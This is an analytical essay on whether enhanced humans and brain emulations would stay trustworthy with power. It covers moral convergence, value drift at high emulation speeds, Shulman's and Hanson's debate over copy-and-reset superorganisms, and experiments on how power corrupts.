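Some philosophers hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. These *ideal-advisor theories*, or full-information theories, seem to give her a way to check where her reflection should lead.

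In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asks how the advisor could learn what each possible life is like from the inside, as the account requires. Some lives depend on ignorance. For example, a woman who remembers 40 other lives can't find out what it is like to live happily in a remote village without ever having heard of anything else. If the advisor lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she must eventually recover all the memories at once, and there is no particular reason to think she would then compare the lives fairly.

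Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that the fully informed advisor could not remain the same person as the woman she advises. What someone notices and finds moving depends on her character, so an advisor who could appreciate every life would need a different character from the woman's. The woman might reasonably ask why she should do what such a different person wants.

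Carlsmith imagines that the stranger has a brain the size of a galaxy and calls him galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in extremely complex patterns. He says the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The ordinary Joe could create either this world or a field of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has gone mad. A radically enhanced woman's husband might be in the same position, and so might the woman herself the day before her operation.

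Smaller changes raise the same question. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist who learns that it would do the same to him. If being fully informed includes reading the book, his ideal self is an egoist. Even if he eventually read everything, his final values might depend on whether he read the novel before or after the philosophy.

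Someone therefore has to choose the method of reflection. Carlsmith argues that facts about the world don't single out one method, since they don't determine how much weight to give intuitions or simplicity. If the person chooses by her present attitudes, she may be mistaken about those too. If her ideal self chooses, the definition of that self is circular, and almost any method would win approval, because a skilled brainwasher can make his victim describe the brainwashing as enlightenment.

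Carlsmith thinks a wide range of methods might lead to similar values, and that even if they didn't, few of his possible ideal selves would want to fill the universe with helium. One commenter suggested improving the conditions for reflection in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next, starting with obvious repairs such as removing the threat of disaster. That seems a good way to begin. But Gandhi's pills show that a chain of approvals can end in values the original person would hate, and the commenter agreed that even the simplest steps involve value judgments.

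### Moral progress as discovery

Moral realists, who think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, have a better reason to expect convergence, because people who reason well about facts often come to agree. Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* that this is already happening. Over several centuries, opinion in many cultures has turned against slavery, torture, wars of conquest and the subjection of women. Random drift wouldn't have moved so many societies in one direction for so long. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people have been gradually correcting their mistakes.

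Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) answers Huemer with a dialogue about clothes. Fashion has become much plainer since the time of Louis XIV, but nobody thinks people discovered that plain clothes are objectively correct. Ornate clothes used to show that someone was rich, and they stopped doing so once the middle class could afford them. One speaker argues that growing wealth also caused the change in morality, and credits the point to Hanson's reply to Huemer.

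Forethought adds other explanations. Liberal values may owe their success to luck, and might have done worse if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Industrial societies may prosper more when they are fairly equal. Nations and churches also conform under pressure. In 1890, while the federal government was trying to stop polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people with modern values will naturally see the approach to modern values as progress. For a total utilitarian, the fall in family size may have been an enormous loss, because more than a billion people might now be living in the United States if American fertility had never dropped below four children per woman.

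These explanations are compatible with Huemer's. Some people did change their minds about slavery because of arguments, and then used laws and warships to change other people's behaviour. If arguments caused most of the moral improvement, enhanced people who reason better might keep improving, but if wealth and social pressure caused most of it, an emulation that doesn't need its neighbours and has nothing to fear from them might stop improving or get worse.

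Even real moral progress might not reach beings that can't speak, strike or protest, as enslaved people and women without the vote could. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, for example. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about future digital minds whose designers could make them enjoy servitude and never complain.

### People who reflect for a living

Professional philosophers are the nearest thing to a test group, since they have spent years studying arguments about morality. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 7,685 philosophers a hundred questions, and 1,785 responded. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. Respondents could choose more than one of the main theories of right action, and about 32% favoured deontology, which emphasises duties, 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their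 results, and 37% favoured virtue ethics.

These results show little convergence so far, but the survey recorded what philosophers believed in one year, not whether their views were moving closer together. People who disagree about theory also agree on many practical cases. Someone who believes in convergence can also argue that human philosophers aren't clever enough for the subject. Forethought quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that the best of them are like dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, enhanced philosophers might agree on questions that still divide ordinary ones.

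In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether training makes moral judgments steadier by giving philosophers and other people the same moral puzzles in different orders. In one puzzle, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the trolley. People who read about pushing first tend to judge the two acts more alike. The philosophers, including those who specialised in ethics, were about as susceptible to this effect as everyone else. The order of the cases also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards.

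In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to take their time and to consider how they might have answered if the case had been presented differently. The order of the cases still affected their answers. These results show that the conclusions experts reach through reflection can depend on what they consider first, and that telling people to think harder doesn't always help. But these were brief online tests of hard cases, so they don't show that a philosopher would give up a lifelong conviction because of what she happened to read first.

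Reflection may also change people's opinions more than their conduct. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed ethicists, other philosophers, and professors in other subjects in the United States. About 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not clearly different from the 45% in other subjects. They also checked voting records and sent emails that appeared to come from students, and the ethicists didn't behave noticeably better. The study can't show how these people would have behaved if they hadn't studied ethics, and perhaps some took it up because they found it hard to be good. Still, the fact that an enhanced researcher has thought deeply about morality is weak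 evidence that she can be trusted.

### Finding the answer and caring about it

Even if moral realism is true and everyone learned the moral facts, people might not act on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the correct view, if there is one, to strike most people as weird and even alien. On some theories, believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person a motive to avoid it. People might then prefer not to find out, just as many don't want to hear a lecture about how much they should give to charity. On other theories, a person can believe that something is wrong without having any motive to avoid it, so people might learn the facts and carry on as before.

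They give the example of someone buying a birthday present for his partner. He might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection he would no longer think his partner deserved special treatment, and would spend the money differently. He will probably buy the present anyway, because he wants particular things, such as his partner's happiness, rather than to do whatever turns out to be best.

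If there are no moral facts, people would be closer to wanting what their own morality recommends, but they would have less reason to agree. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences were best, including kinds that nobody has had yet. Forethought compares expecting them to agree to hoping that both will pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. Shared human preferences might be enough for them to agree that torture is bad and friendship is good, which covers most of ordinary life, but Forethought's comparison is about people who could fill galaxies with whatever they think best.

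In *Morality is Scary* (2021), Dai argues that most people's values come largely from competing for status in their own group, and that the people who design schemes for reflection tend to assume, mistakenly, that others share their wish to discover what is right. He has added elsewhere that people rarely discuss this openly, because admitting that you hold a moral view to gain status would lower your status. He thinks agreement would require at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy, that was convincing enough for everyone to accept.

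If he is right, more intelligence might just make people better at competing for status. Enhanced people who mostly admired one another could push their group's values to extremes and argue for them very well. But people can also gain status by being honest. Scientists compete for it fiercely, partly by finding errors in one another's work.

### Whose reflection counts if convergence fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a nearly ideal future, because he would eventually work out what was good and want to do it. That view would be reasonable if everyone's reflection followed something like the averaging rule and had a good endpoint. Under the majority rule, the future would depend on whether the dictator had started at 0.49 or 0.51.

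Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes leaving the reflection to AI systems. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that well-tested AIs could be wiser and more virtuous than people and should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. It says these AIs should follow the moral facts if there are any, and otherwise act like a parliament whose seats are divided in proportion to the views people would hold after ideal reflection. In his example, 50% of the seats go to totalists, who want the greatest total wellbeing, 30% to people with a person-affecting view, on which, roughly, an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody, and 20% to critical-level theorists, who think that adding a happy life is good only if the life is happy enough.

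He replies to the worry about alien conclusions that human values will change enormously over long periods anyway, unless somebody locks them in, and that most of us would be horrified if an earlier society had locked in its own. This is a strong argument against freezing today's values, but we would still need a way to allocate the seats. The shares depend on what people would believe after ideal reflection, and if different methods of reflection lead to different beliefs, whoever chooses the method also decides who gets a majority. He suggests asking the AI whether a conclusion is objectively right, once people are satisfied that it is good at philosophy. But people would have to judge that while disagreeing about what good philosophy looks like.

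People who still disagree could also trade. Forethought imagines most people wanting an ordinary utopia and a minority wanting the greatest total happiness. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade requires less agreement than convergence does, but each side needs something to bargain with and a reason to keep the bargain. If only one group becomes enhanced, it may not need to bargain with anyone.

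If the values of modestly enhanced researchers failed to converge, that would be tolerable, because they could work on a technical problem without agreeing about the far future, and other people could still overrule them. The same failure would be much more serious if a small group of radically enhanced people or emulations had to decide questions that nobody else could follow. Yudkowsky's rule that preventing something needs less agreement than doing it would help, because a group with mixed values could at least refuse to take steps that some members found appalling.

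That protection depends on who is in the group. If the shares in the parliament example were accurate, a random team of ten would have about an 11% chance of including nobody who would end up a critical-level theorist, and the chance would probably be higher for a team of friends. If a project emulated one woman and ran a thousand copies of her, all of them would begin reflecting from the same starting point.

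## People who run faster and can be copied

A thousand copies of one woman might also do a thousand years of reflecting while their neighbours got through one. *Subjective time* is time as a mind lives it. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation lives 2.7 years in every calendar day, and a century of its life takes 36.5 days. People outside would seem to have almost stopped moving:

| What happens outside | Wait at 5 times human speed | Wait at 1,000 times human speed |
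|---|---|---|
| A colleague pauses for one second | 5 seconds | 17 minutes |
| A friend answers after an hour | 5 hours | 6 weeks |
| A friend answers the next day | 5 days | 2.7 years |
| A review board holds its monthly meeting | 5 months | 83 years |
| An auditor comes once a year | 5 years | 1,000 years |

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of emulations, which he calls ems, and takes 1,000 times human speed as typical. Two ems at that speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware is within about 15 kilometres of each other, because signals take time to travel. Across the Atlantic, the speed of light alone would add more than half a minute to each exchange, as the ems experience it.

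*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo written with help from an AI model, gives reasons to doubt such speeds. A detailed brain model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every processor must finish one step before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in ten microseconds, less time than current chips need for the calculation alone. The memo therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed. The largest simulation it mentions, of 86 billion simplified neurons in 2024, ran at about 1/120 of real time. At that speed, a simulated person would live through about three days in a year. Specialised chips or a cruder model might raise the limit, but nobody knows whether a cruder model would preserve the person.

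Speed is also much of the attraction of emulations. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon imagines a country with a four-year lead over its rivals, like the American lead with the atomic bomb. If it had emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years to design safety measures for AI. Computers would seem correspondingly slow to these researchers, which Salamon counts as an advantage because they could keep track of the AI programs they were testing. But they would also wait 2.7 years for a one-day experiment, so they would spend most of the 4,000 years thinking, with mainly one another for company.

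### How far a fast mind might drift

Suppose a woman's values shift by about *s* in each year she lives. If every shift goes in a random direction, many of them cancel out, and after *n* years she will typically be *s*√*n* from where she began. If they all go in the same direction, she will be *ns* away. But other people might also pull her back towards shared norms, so that each year she loses a fraction *k* of whatever distance has built up. Her distance then levels off, at about *s*/√(*k*(2 − *k*)) for random shifts and *s*/*k* for steady ones. With *k* at 10%, she moves this far in one calendar year:

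| How her values change | At human speed | At 5 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shifts | *s* | 2.2*s* | 32*s* |
| Steady shifts | *s* | 5*s* | 1,000*s* |
| Random shifts with a pull back | *s* | 1.9*s* | 2.3*s* |
| Steady shifts with a pull back | *s* | 4.1*s* | 10*s* |

Nobody can measure values in units of *s*, so the numbers are useful only for comparison. At 1,000 times human speed, even a modest pull back makes a very large difference.

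Running fast doesn't make the emulation's values drift more in each year she experiences. A woman who somehow lived for 1,000 ordinary years would change just as much, but other people would have centuries to notice and respond. The emulation would change that much in a single calendar year.

The yearly shifts might also shrink with age. Hanson expects brains to become inflexible as they adapt to their surroundings, so that ems have to retire within a few subjective centuries. If each year's shift were 2% smaller than the last, random shifts would move her only about 5*s* in total, and steady ones 50*s*. But Hanson is mainly concerned with whether older ems can compete for work. A mind too rigid to drift might also be unable to learn that it had been wrong.

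### What could pull a fast mind back

For an ordinary woman, much of the pull comes from people who react at once. If she makes a contemptuous remark about the neighbours, her husband looks up within a second. If she ran at 1,000 times human speed, she would wait about a quarter of an hour for that look. If he objected the next morning, more than a year would have passed for her since she made the remark.

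She could slow down to see him, since Hanson expects ems to change speed by moving to different hardware. But this uses up the calendar. If she spends a fraction *p* of her lived time at human speed and the rest at 1,000 times, her average speed is

1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/1,000)

Spending half her life with ordinary people would therefore cut her average speed to about twice human speed, and spending a tenth would cut it to about ten times. If she slowed down for one calendar day in every ten, she would experience 25 years away from her husband before each day with him.

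Other emulations could respond to her at her speed. If 100 of them kept one another close to the group's average, and their values shifted independently, the average would move only about 3*s* in a calendar year. But staying close to the average wouldn't prevent changes they all make together, and people who share their work and surroundings for a thousand years will probably make many of those. Copies of one person would make even more. Hanson also expects children to be rare among emulations, so such a community might have few to bring up.

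Letters from home and a written constitution would stay the same however long the emulations consulted them, but the fast minds reading them would decide what they meant. An earlier saved version of an emulation would be a better judge of her, because engineers could run it at her speed. They could also replace her with it.

### Saving, copying and deleting

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, works out what might follow if engineers did this all the time. A *superorganism*, in his sense, is a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In an Oxford talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he compared such groups to colonies of social insects and to the cells of a body. One could work like this:

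1. Engineers regularly save the state of an emulated worker and find the moment when she was working best.
2. They start copies from that moment and test them to find out where her loyalties lie.
3. When a short job comes up, they start a fresh copy, which works on it for perhaps an hour.
4. They delete the copy and give its computing power to another fresh one.
5. If a job needs preparation, one copy learns what is necessary, and the engineers save her again and use that state for the rest of the work.

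Shulman thinks that starting each task with a fresh copy of a rested emulation might multiply output severalfold for any task that takes less than an hour, because tiredness, boredom and sleep reduce human output so much. Engineers could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best pupils as templates for the next generation and delete the others.

The procedure holds values steady because each copy ends before it has much time to change. In the model above, random shifts over one hour come to about 1% of a typical year's shift, and the next copy starts again with the original's values. After a thousand years of hourly copies, the last copy's values would be no further from the original's than the first copy's were.

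Resetting works less well if the copies have to build on one another's thinking. One online proposal would emulate an ethical scientist, run her at very high speed, reset her every subjective hour and let her pass only a written library to her next copy. At 250 words a minute, reading 15,000 words would take her whole hour. A commenter suggested resetting her once a week instead, which would give her more time to work but also more time to change. The library could also pass on changes, since an argument that misled one copy would probably mislead the next. If engineers saved her again whenever she had learned something useful, they would also save whatever else had changed in her. After a thousand saved states, each a year older than the last, she would have drifted the full 32*s*.

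Resets undo moral growth along with value drift. If the woman looked down on some group of people the morning engineers saved her state, every copy would too, and none would live long enough to grow out of it.

### Why competition would favour groups ready to die

Many people would refuse to take part, but a project needs only one person who agrees, because engineers can copy her. Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would lead them to accept deletion. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Deletion is a harder case, because the person the machine builds remembers everything, while a deleted copy leaves behind only other copies who never knew about its last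 hour. Other people might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway. For example, a soldier might be willing to die for her country, knowing that another copy will take up her commitments.

Even a woman who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to encourage this attitude. If she is about to become two copies and cares about both equally, she will want them to care equally about each other.

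Competition would then increase the number of people who accept deletion. Shulman expects owners of computers to keep making copies until an emulation earns only enough to rent its hardware. Suppose the rent is $100 a day, and an emulated woman who refuses deletion earns exactly that. A group that accepts deletion earns $130 a day from the same hardware, so it can bid the rent up to $110. She can then no longer afford the hardware she needs to exist, even though nobody has changed her mind or broken a law.

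Shared values would also help where contracts are hard to enforce. A firm that has spent a fortune training an excellent emulation will lose its profits if pirates copy her freely or her own copies multiply too fast. A superorganism could limit its numbers without relying on courts, because all its members would want the group to prosper.

Shulman gives the example of a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy completely but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. People who care about their own survival would never start it. A superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies and might regard the losses as ordinary turnover. A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman thinks many countries would drop their bans if a rival that allowed them had an economy that doubled every few weeks.

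### One set of values for a whole state

A superorganism could fill an army, a civil service and a police force with officials who all had the same tested values. Shulman imagines that there might be enough officials to assign one to each of the other residents, and that a fresh copy would replace each official before her opinions changed. The result could be good or terrible, depending on the values in the saved state. The officials could uphold a liberal democratic constitution, stop anyone building weapons of mass destruction and limit the copying that drives wages down. They could equally keep a totalitarian government in power permanently, since no official would serve long enough to lose faith in it.

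Rival governments might also use copies to keep agreements. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams with members from each side, running inside software whose code anyone could read. The inspectors could examine everything but send out only short public messages, and engineers would regularly reset them to a saved state so they couldn't take military secrets home. Each inspector could independently warn the world if someone broke the treaty. Shulman thinks such teams, used on a large enough scale, could support a *singleton*, a single authority able to control competition worldwide.

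### Whether contracts could replace shared values

Hanson disputes much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepts that copies of one highly trained worker might do all the jobs of a certain kind and would cooperate more easily. But he sees no reason for such groups to grow until they run a civilisation. In nature and in business, values are closely aligned within a brain or a team and much less so across a species or a nation, which suggests that sharing them gets harder as groups grow.

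He thinks Shulman treats values as a small file that engineers could easily store in every part of a large mind. If values are mixed up with everything else a mind has learned, copies that adapt to different work will also come to want different things, and finding and removing the differences might take a great deal of work. There may also be no way to merge the copies afterwards into one mind with all their skills. A superorganism that always returned to one saved state would therefore have to send the same generalist to every job, who would be worse at each than the best specialist.

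Hanson thinks ordinary property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains more cheaply. Before copying, an em could agree that the new copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live, much as farmers have long faced starvation when their land yielded too little. Ems would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from copies of other people, and extending those rights to copies of the same person would cost little more.

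This is a strong reply to the idea that one superorganism would naturally take over the world. It is weaker where nobody can enforce a contract, such as between countries at war, and for jobs that need little invention. A team that repeated the same inspection a million times would lose little by never learning anything. Hanson also accepts a milder version of Shulman's selection effect, because he expects some selection for ems who are peaceful about the end of their contracts.

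Contracts are also of little use if thieves can take the hardware. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation is comparatively safe if people can enforce ownership of computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if that time is easy to steal. A government that stole processors could immediately fill them with workers or soldiers. Hanson expects most ems to fear the theft of their own minds as well, since a thief could torture or enslave the copy. A thief could also use Shulman's testing method against the original, by starting the stolen copy a thousand times, trying a different lie each time, and then telling the original the lie that worked.

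Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research and open-source software, although they warn that openness may be more dangerous if nobody can make computers secure. They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual.

The memo on emulation and the AI transition suggests that emulation's effects would be slow on current hardware. It estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 advanced AI chips and cost $40,000 an hour, which is 40 to 200 times the cost of a senior professional. All the world's AI chips in 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations. On these figures, wages are a long way from falling to the price of hardware. The memo also predicts that trained AI will do almost all mental work more cheaply. If it does, emulations may never create the crowded labour market that Shulman and Hanson describe.

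### What competition might remove

Hanson's book describes what could happen if hardware became cheap and emulations ("ems") did most of the work. Once scans of about 1,000 people compete for jobs, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to emulated minds, he expects nearly all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware. In his scenario, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive *clans*, each made up of all the copies of one person. Ems work perhaps 12 hours a day. *Spurs*, copies that are created at the start of the working day and end or retire when it finishes, do most of the work. Successful ems tend to be clever, conscientious, agreeable and religious, and their culture values honour, order and hard work above leisure and variety.

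Selective copying could change a society's values even if no individual's values drifted. If one person in a thousand enjoys 12-hour days and employers copy only her, the workforce will come to consist of people who love work. Every copy would pass a continuity test, but most of the other 999 people's values would have disappeared from the workforce. Hanson considers such changes an adaptation to new circumstances, like the changes that turned foragers into farmers, and says that most ems would think it good to be an em. Their approval would be weak evidence that their lives are good, because people who hated being ems would probably seldom be copied.

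Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) raises the more extreme possibility that competition, without a singleton to restrain it, could eventually remove happiness, humour and even conscious experience. Salamon explains that engineers might learn to build job skills without the other parts of a mind that have always come with them. For example, an emulated accountant might spend five minutes of every hour missing her daughter. An edited copy without that feeling would get 9% more done, and once wages had fallen to the cost of hardware, the original could no longer pay her rent. Shulman adds that competition could force people to adopt changes that raise productivity even if they also raise the risk of insanity or altered values.

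Hanson expects much smaller losses. He thinks human brains are so complex that ems would be unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, although they might be less inclined toward art, sex or parenting. His view depends on how long engineers remain ignorant of how brains work, but Shulman's method might not require that knowledge. Engineers could make changes blindly in thousands of copies, delete the many that went mad and keep the few that worked better. *ems evolve* (2017) criticizes these fears, yet it finds Bostrom's cautious statement of the problem hard to disagree with. It treats the problem as a question about the distant future.

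Shulman thinks emulations would try to form a singleton to prevent such losses. That would reduce the danger from competition, but a singleton with bad values might never lose power. Competition might also have made the emulations quite inhuman before they formed one. He therefore suggests shaping the character of the earliest emulations, when people have the most influence over them.

### The moral cost of deletion

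A project that runs a single emulated worker at 1,000 times human speed and resets it every subjective hour would delete nearly nine million copies in a calendar year. If each copy is a person and each deletion is a death, the project would kill about as many people every year as live in London.

People disagree about whether deleting a copy is death. Hanson says that ems would see a finished spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that continuity of psychology, such as memories and character, matters much more in survival than identity does. On a generous reading of his view, a copy that ends after an hour has lost an hour, much like someone who can't remember last night's party. On a narrower view, the copy dies, and another copy's survival helps it no more than having a twin would help a dying woman.

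The comparison with a forgotten party is less convincing for copies that live longer. A copy that has run for ten years may have a husband and a half-written book, and the saved state contains no memory of either. Shorter runs reduce the loss and the time for values to change, but hard research may take years.

In the discussion of hourly resets, one commenter called them mass murder. Others said they would volunteer, though one wanted some short trial runs first. But a woman who consents in advance can't be sure that a copy of her will still agree an hour later. If the project deletes the copy anyway, it kills someone who is asking to live. If it lets the copy stay, resets will fail when they are most needed, because copies that have drifted are the most likely to object.

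Pausing a copy who objects would be a compromise. The memo estimates that the state of an emulation's synapses would fill three to five petabytes. At the memo's price for cloud storage, keeping that data would cost roughly $80,000 a month, about as much as running her for two hours. Storing only what had changed since the last save would probably cost much less. Someone could restart her later, but if nobody did, she would be no better off than if she had been deleted.

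Salamon accepts that moral objections might rule out repeatedly testing and resetting emulations, and thinks emulations would still have some advantages. For instance, they might take a longer view because they could expect to live for a very long time. But a project that never deleted anyone would have to limit drift in other ways, perhaps by running its people closer to human speed and letting them spend more of their lives with everyone else.

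## What unchecked power has done to people

Limiting value drift wouldn't stop people from doing harm that they had always been willing to do. Every tyrant in history had a human brain and grew up among human beings, which suggests a simple argument:

1. Human beings with unchecked power have often done terrible things.
2. Greatly enhanced people and emulations could hold such power.
3. A mind's human origin is therefore no guarantee that it will treat others well.

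Power over people is unchecked when they can't refuse, leave or punish the powerful person for harming them. A few examples of tyrants are enough to support the conclusion, but they don't show how likely an enhanced person would be to become a tyrant. That depends on why past rulers behaved as they did and whether the same causes would affect her. The second premise also fits some people better than others. A woman who gains 30 IQ points can still lose an election or go to prison, while thousands of copies of a fast emulation might be able to take over a state.

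### Why powerful people behave badly

People usually give one of three explanations, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is true | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad people seek power | Rulers were worse than other people before they ruled, and those who get power by birth or by lot behave no worse than anyone else would | Choose people in ways that don't reward ambition and ruthlessness |
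| Power changes people | People get worse the longer they hold power, and stay worse for a while after losing it | Keep terms short and return people to ordinary life |
| Power reveals what was there | People behave worse as soon as they have the option, and stop when they lose it | Try people out with a little power first, and keep limits on the rest |

Suppose a warehouse manager cheats his staff out of their overtime pay. He may have wanted the job because it would let him steal. Years of deference may have convinced him that the staff owed him something. Or perhaps he was always willing to take money that nobody would miss. The payroll would look the same in each case, so to tell which explanation is right, the owner would have to find out what the manager was like before he got the job, when the cheating started, and whether he steals where he has no authority.

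Selection could have a large effect. If one person in 100 had strong malevolent traits, and such people were 20 times as likely as others to reach supreme power, they would make up about 17% of rulers. But the other 83% would lack strong malevolent traits, so if most unchecked rulers behaved badly, selection for those traits couldn't be the main reason.

Slave owners are a useful comparison because many inherited their power. About a quarter of free families in the American slave states owned slaves in 1860, far too many for all of them to have been unusually malevolent. They could whip people, sell them away from their children and rape them with little to fear from the law, and many did. Their society also taught them that this was acceptable, so power was not the only influence on them.

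### Dictators with malevolent traits

Althaus and Baumann (2020) put more weight on character in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had strong malevolent traits, and they count sadism among such traits. Stalin turned on his friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler had a film made of the deaths of men who had plotted to kill him and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched it repeatedly. Mao is said to have enjoyed watching torture, though some of the evidence comes from a biography that many historians of China have criticised.

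Althaus and Baumann concede that it is hard to judge the personality of someone long dead. Historians may also look harder for signs of malevolence in rulers who did great harm, and overlook them in rulers who did good. If they diagnose a ruler as malevolent partly because he committed atrocities, the diagnosis can't explain why he committed them.

They also accept that violent ideologies have plausibly shaped history much more than rulers' personalities have. Circumstances matter too, because someone who is reluctant to murder and betray people is at a disadvantage in a collapsing state. They reply that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. However, the constraints on the three men also differed, which weakens the comparison. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office in 1964, which nobody managed to do to Stalin.

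The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, whom Althaus and Baumann cite, provide better evidence that individuals matter. They studied national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with politics. Economic growth changed more than chance would explain after these deaths, mainly in countries where the leader had faced few constraints. The finding is about growth rather than cruelty, but it suggests that a ruler's character and choices matter more when nobody can overrule him.

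Some autocrats have ruled fairly well. Althaus and Baumann name Juan Carlos I of Spain, Atatürk, Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. They also point out that hereditary monarchy, like a lottery, should make malevolent people about as common among rulers as in the general population. Heirs are therefore a rough test of whether selection explains tyranny. Ivan the Terrible inherited his throne at three and later set a private army on his own subjects, so someone can become a tyrant without having schemed for power. But Ivan also grew up at a violent court, so his case is weak evidence of what power would do to someone with an ordinary childhood.

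### Experiments with real power

Researchers can rule out selection by giving power to people at random. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with 478 students at a Swiss business school, 162 of whom became leaders. Each leader decided alone how to divide money with anonymous followers in the same room. A leader with one follower could keep the standard division, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had three followers, and some had a fourth option worth 150 extra points, which cost their followers 180 in total. The researchers estimated how likely leaders were to enrich themselves at their followers' expense:

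| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

A second experiment had 168 leaders, who made five decisions in each of three stages. Beforehand, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% chose the option that hurt followers. All the leaders began with one follower. Some then gained two more followers, and later the fourth option. Among leaders who had not endorsed hurting followers, 47% of those whose power stayed low never hurt followers in the last two stages, compared with only 19% of those who gained power.

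It is less clear from these results whether power changes people or reveals what they were already like. Extra power also gave leaders better options. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each, and the fourth option tripled what the leader could gain. Someone might turn down 50 points and accept 150 without any change in character. To show a lasting change, the researchers would have had to take the extra power away and see whether the leaders still behaved worse with their original options. More than half of the leaders with little power also broke their own standard at least once.

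*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) found some evidence that power changes how people think. It used the same game with 177 leaders drawn from 445 students, and also examined how the leaders reasoned about moral issues outside the game. Leaders with three followers relied less on principles such as justice and the good of the group than leaders with one. Giving leaders a fourth option made them more selfish, but apparently not by changing their moral reasoning. Having more followers may therefore have changed how the leaders thought, while having more options may only have let them take more. The experiment can't show how long such a change would last.

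If power does change people, a growing sense of entitlement might be one reason. Mead et al. (2018) tested whether gaining power makes people more narcissistic, and expected the largest effect in those with high testosterone. According to *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018), they found a link between high testosterone, entitlement and willingness to exploit others. Bendahan and colleagues had also found that misconduct rose most among powerful leaders with high testosterone. Engineers could raise or lower an emulation's hormone settings, as they could its dopamine settings.

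### Whether good character protects people

Bendahan and colleagues gave their leaders a personality questionnaire weeks before the second experiment. Leaders who scored higher on honesty hurt their followers less often at the start, but as their power grew, their misconduct rose about as much as other leaders' did. If that is generally true, a project that chose honest people would see less misconduct at first but would still have to limit their power.

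Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured participants' *moral identity*, which is how important traits such as being fair and caring are to someone's sense of self. They then asked some participants to write about a time they had felt powerful and others to write about an ordinary day. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, 102 undergraduates could each take up to ten points from a shared pool. More points gave them a better chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win. Those who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among those who had written about feeling powerful, students with a weak moral identity took 7.5 points and those with a strong one took 5.5.

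The researchers also surveyed 173 working adults. Assertive people were more likely than passive ones to say they had cheated their employer in the past week if they had a weak moral identity, but less likely if they had a strong one. In later experiments that Lamprinakos describes, power could raise or lower cheating, depending on the thoughts people already had.

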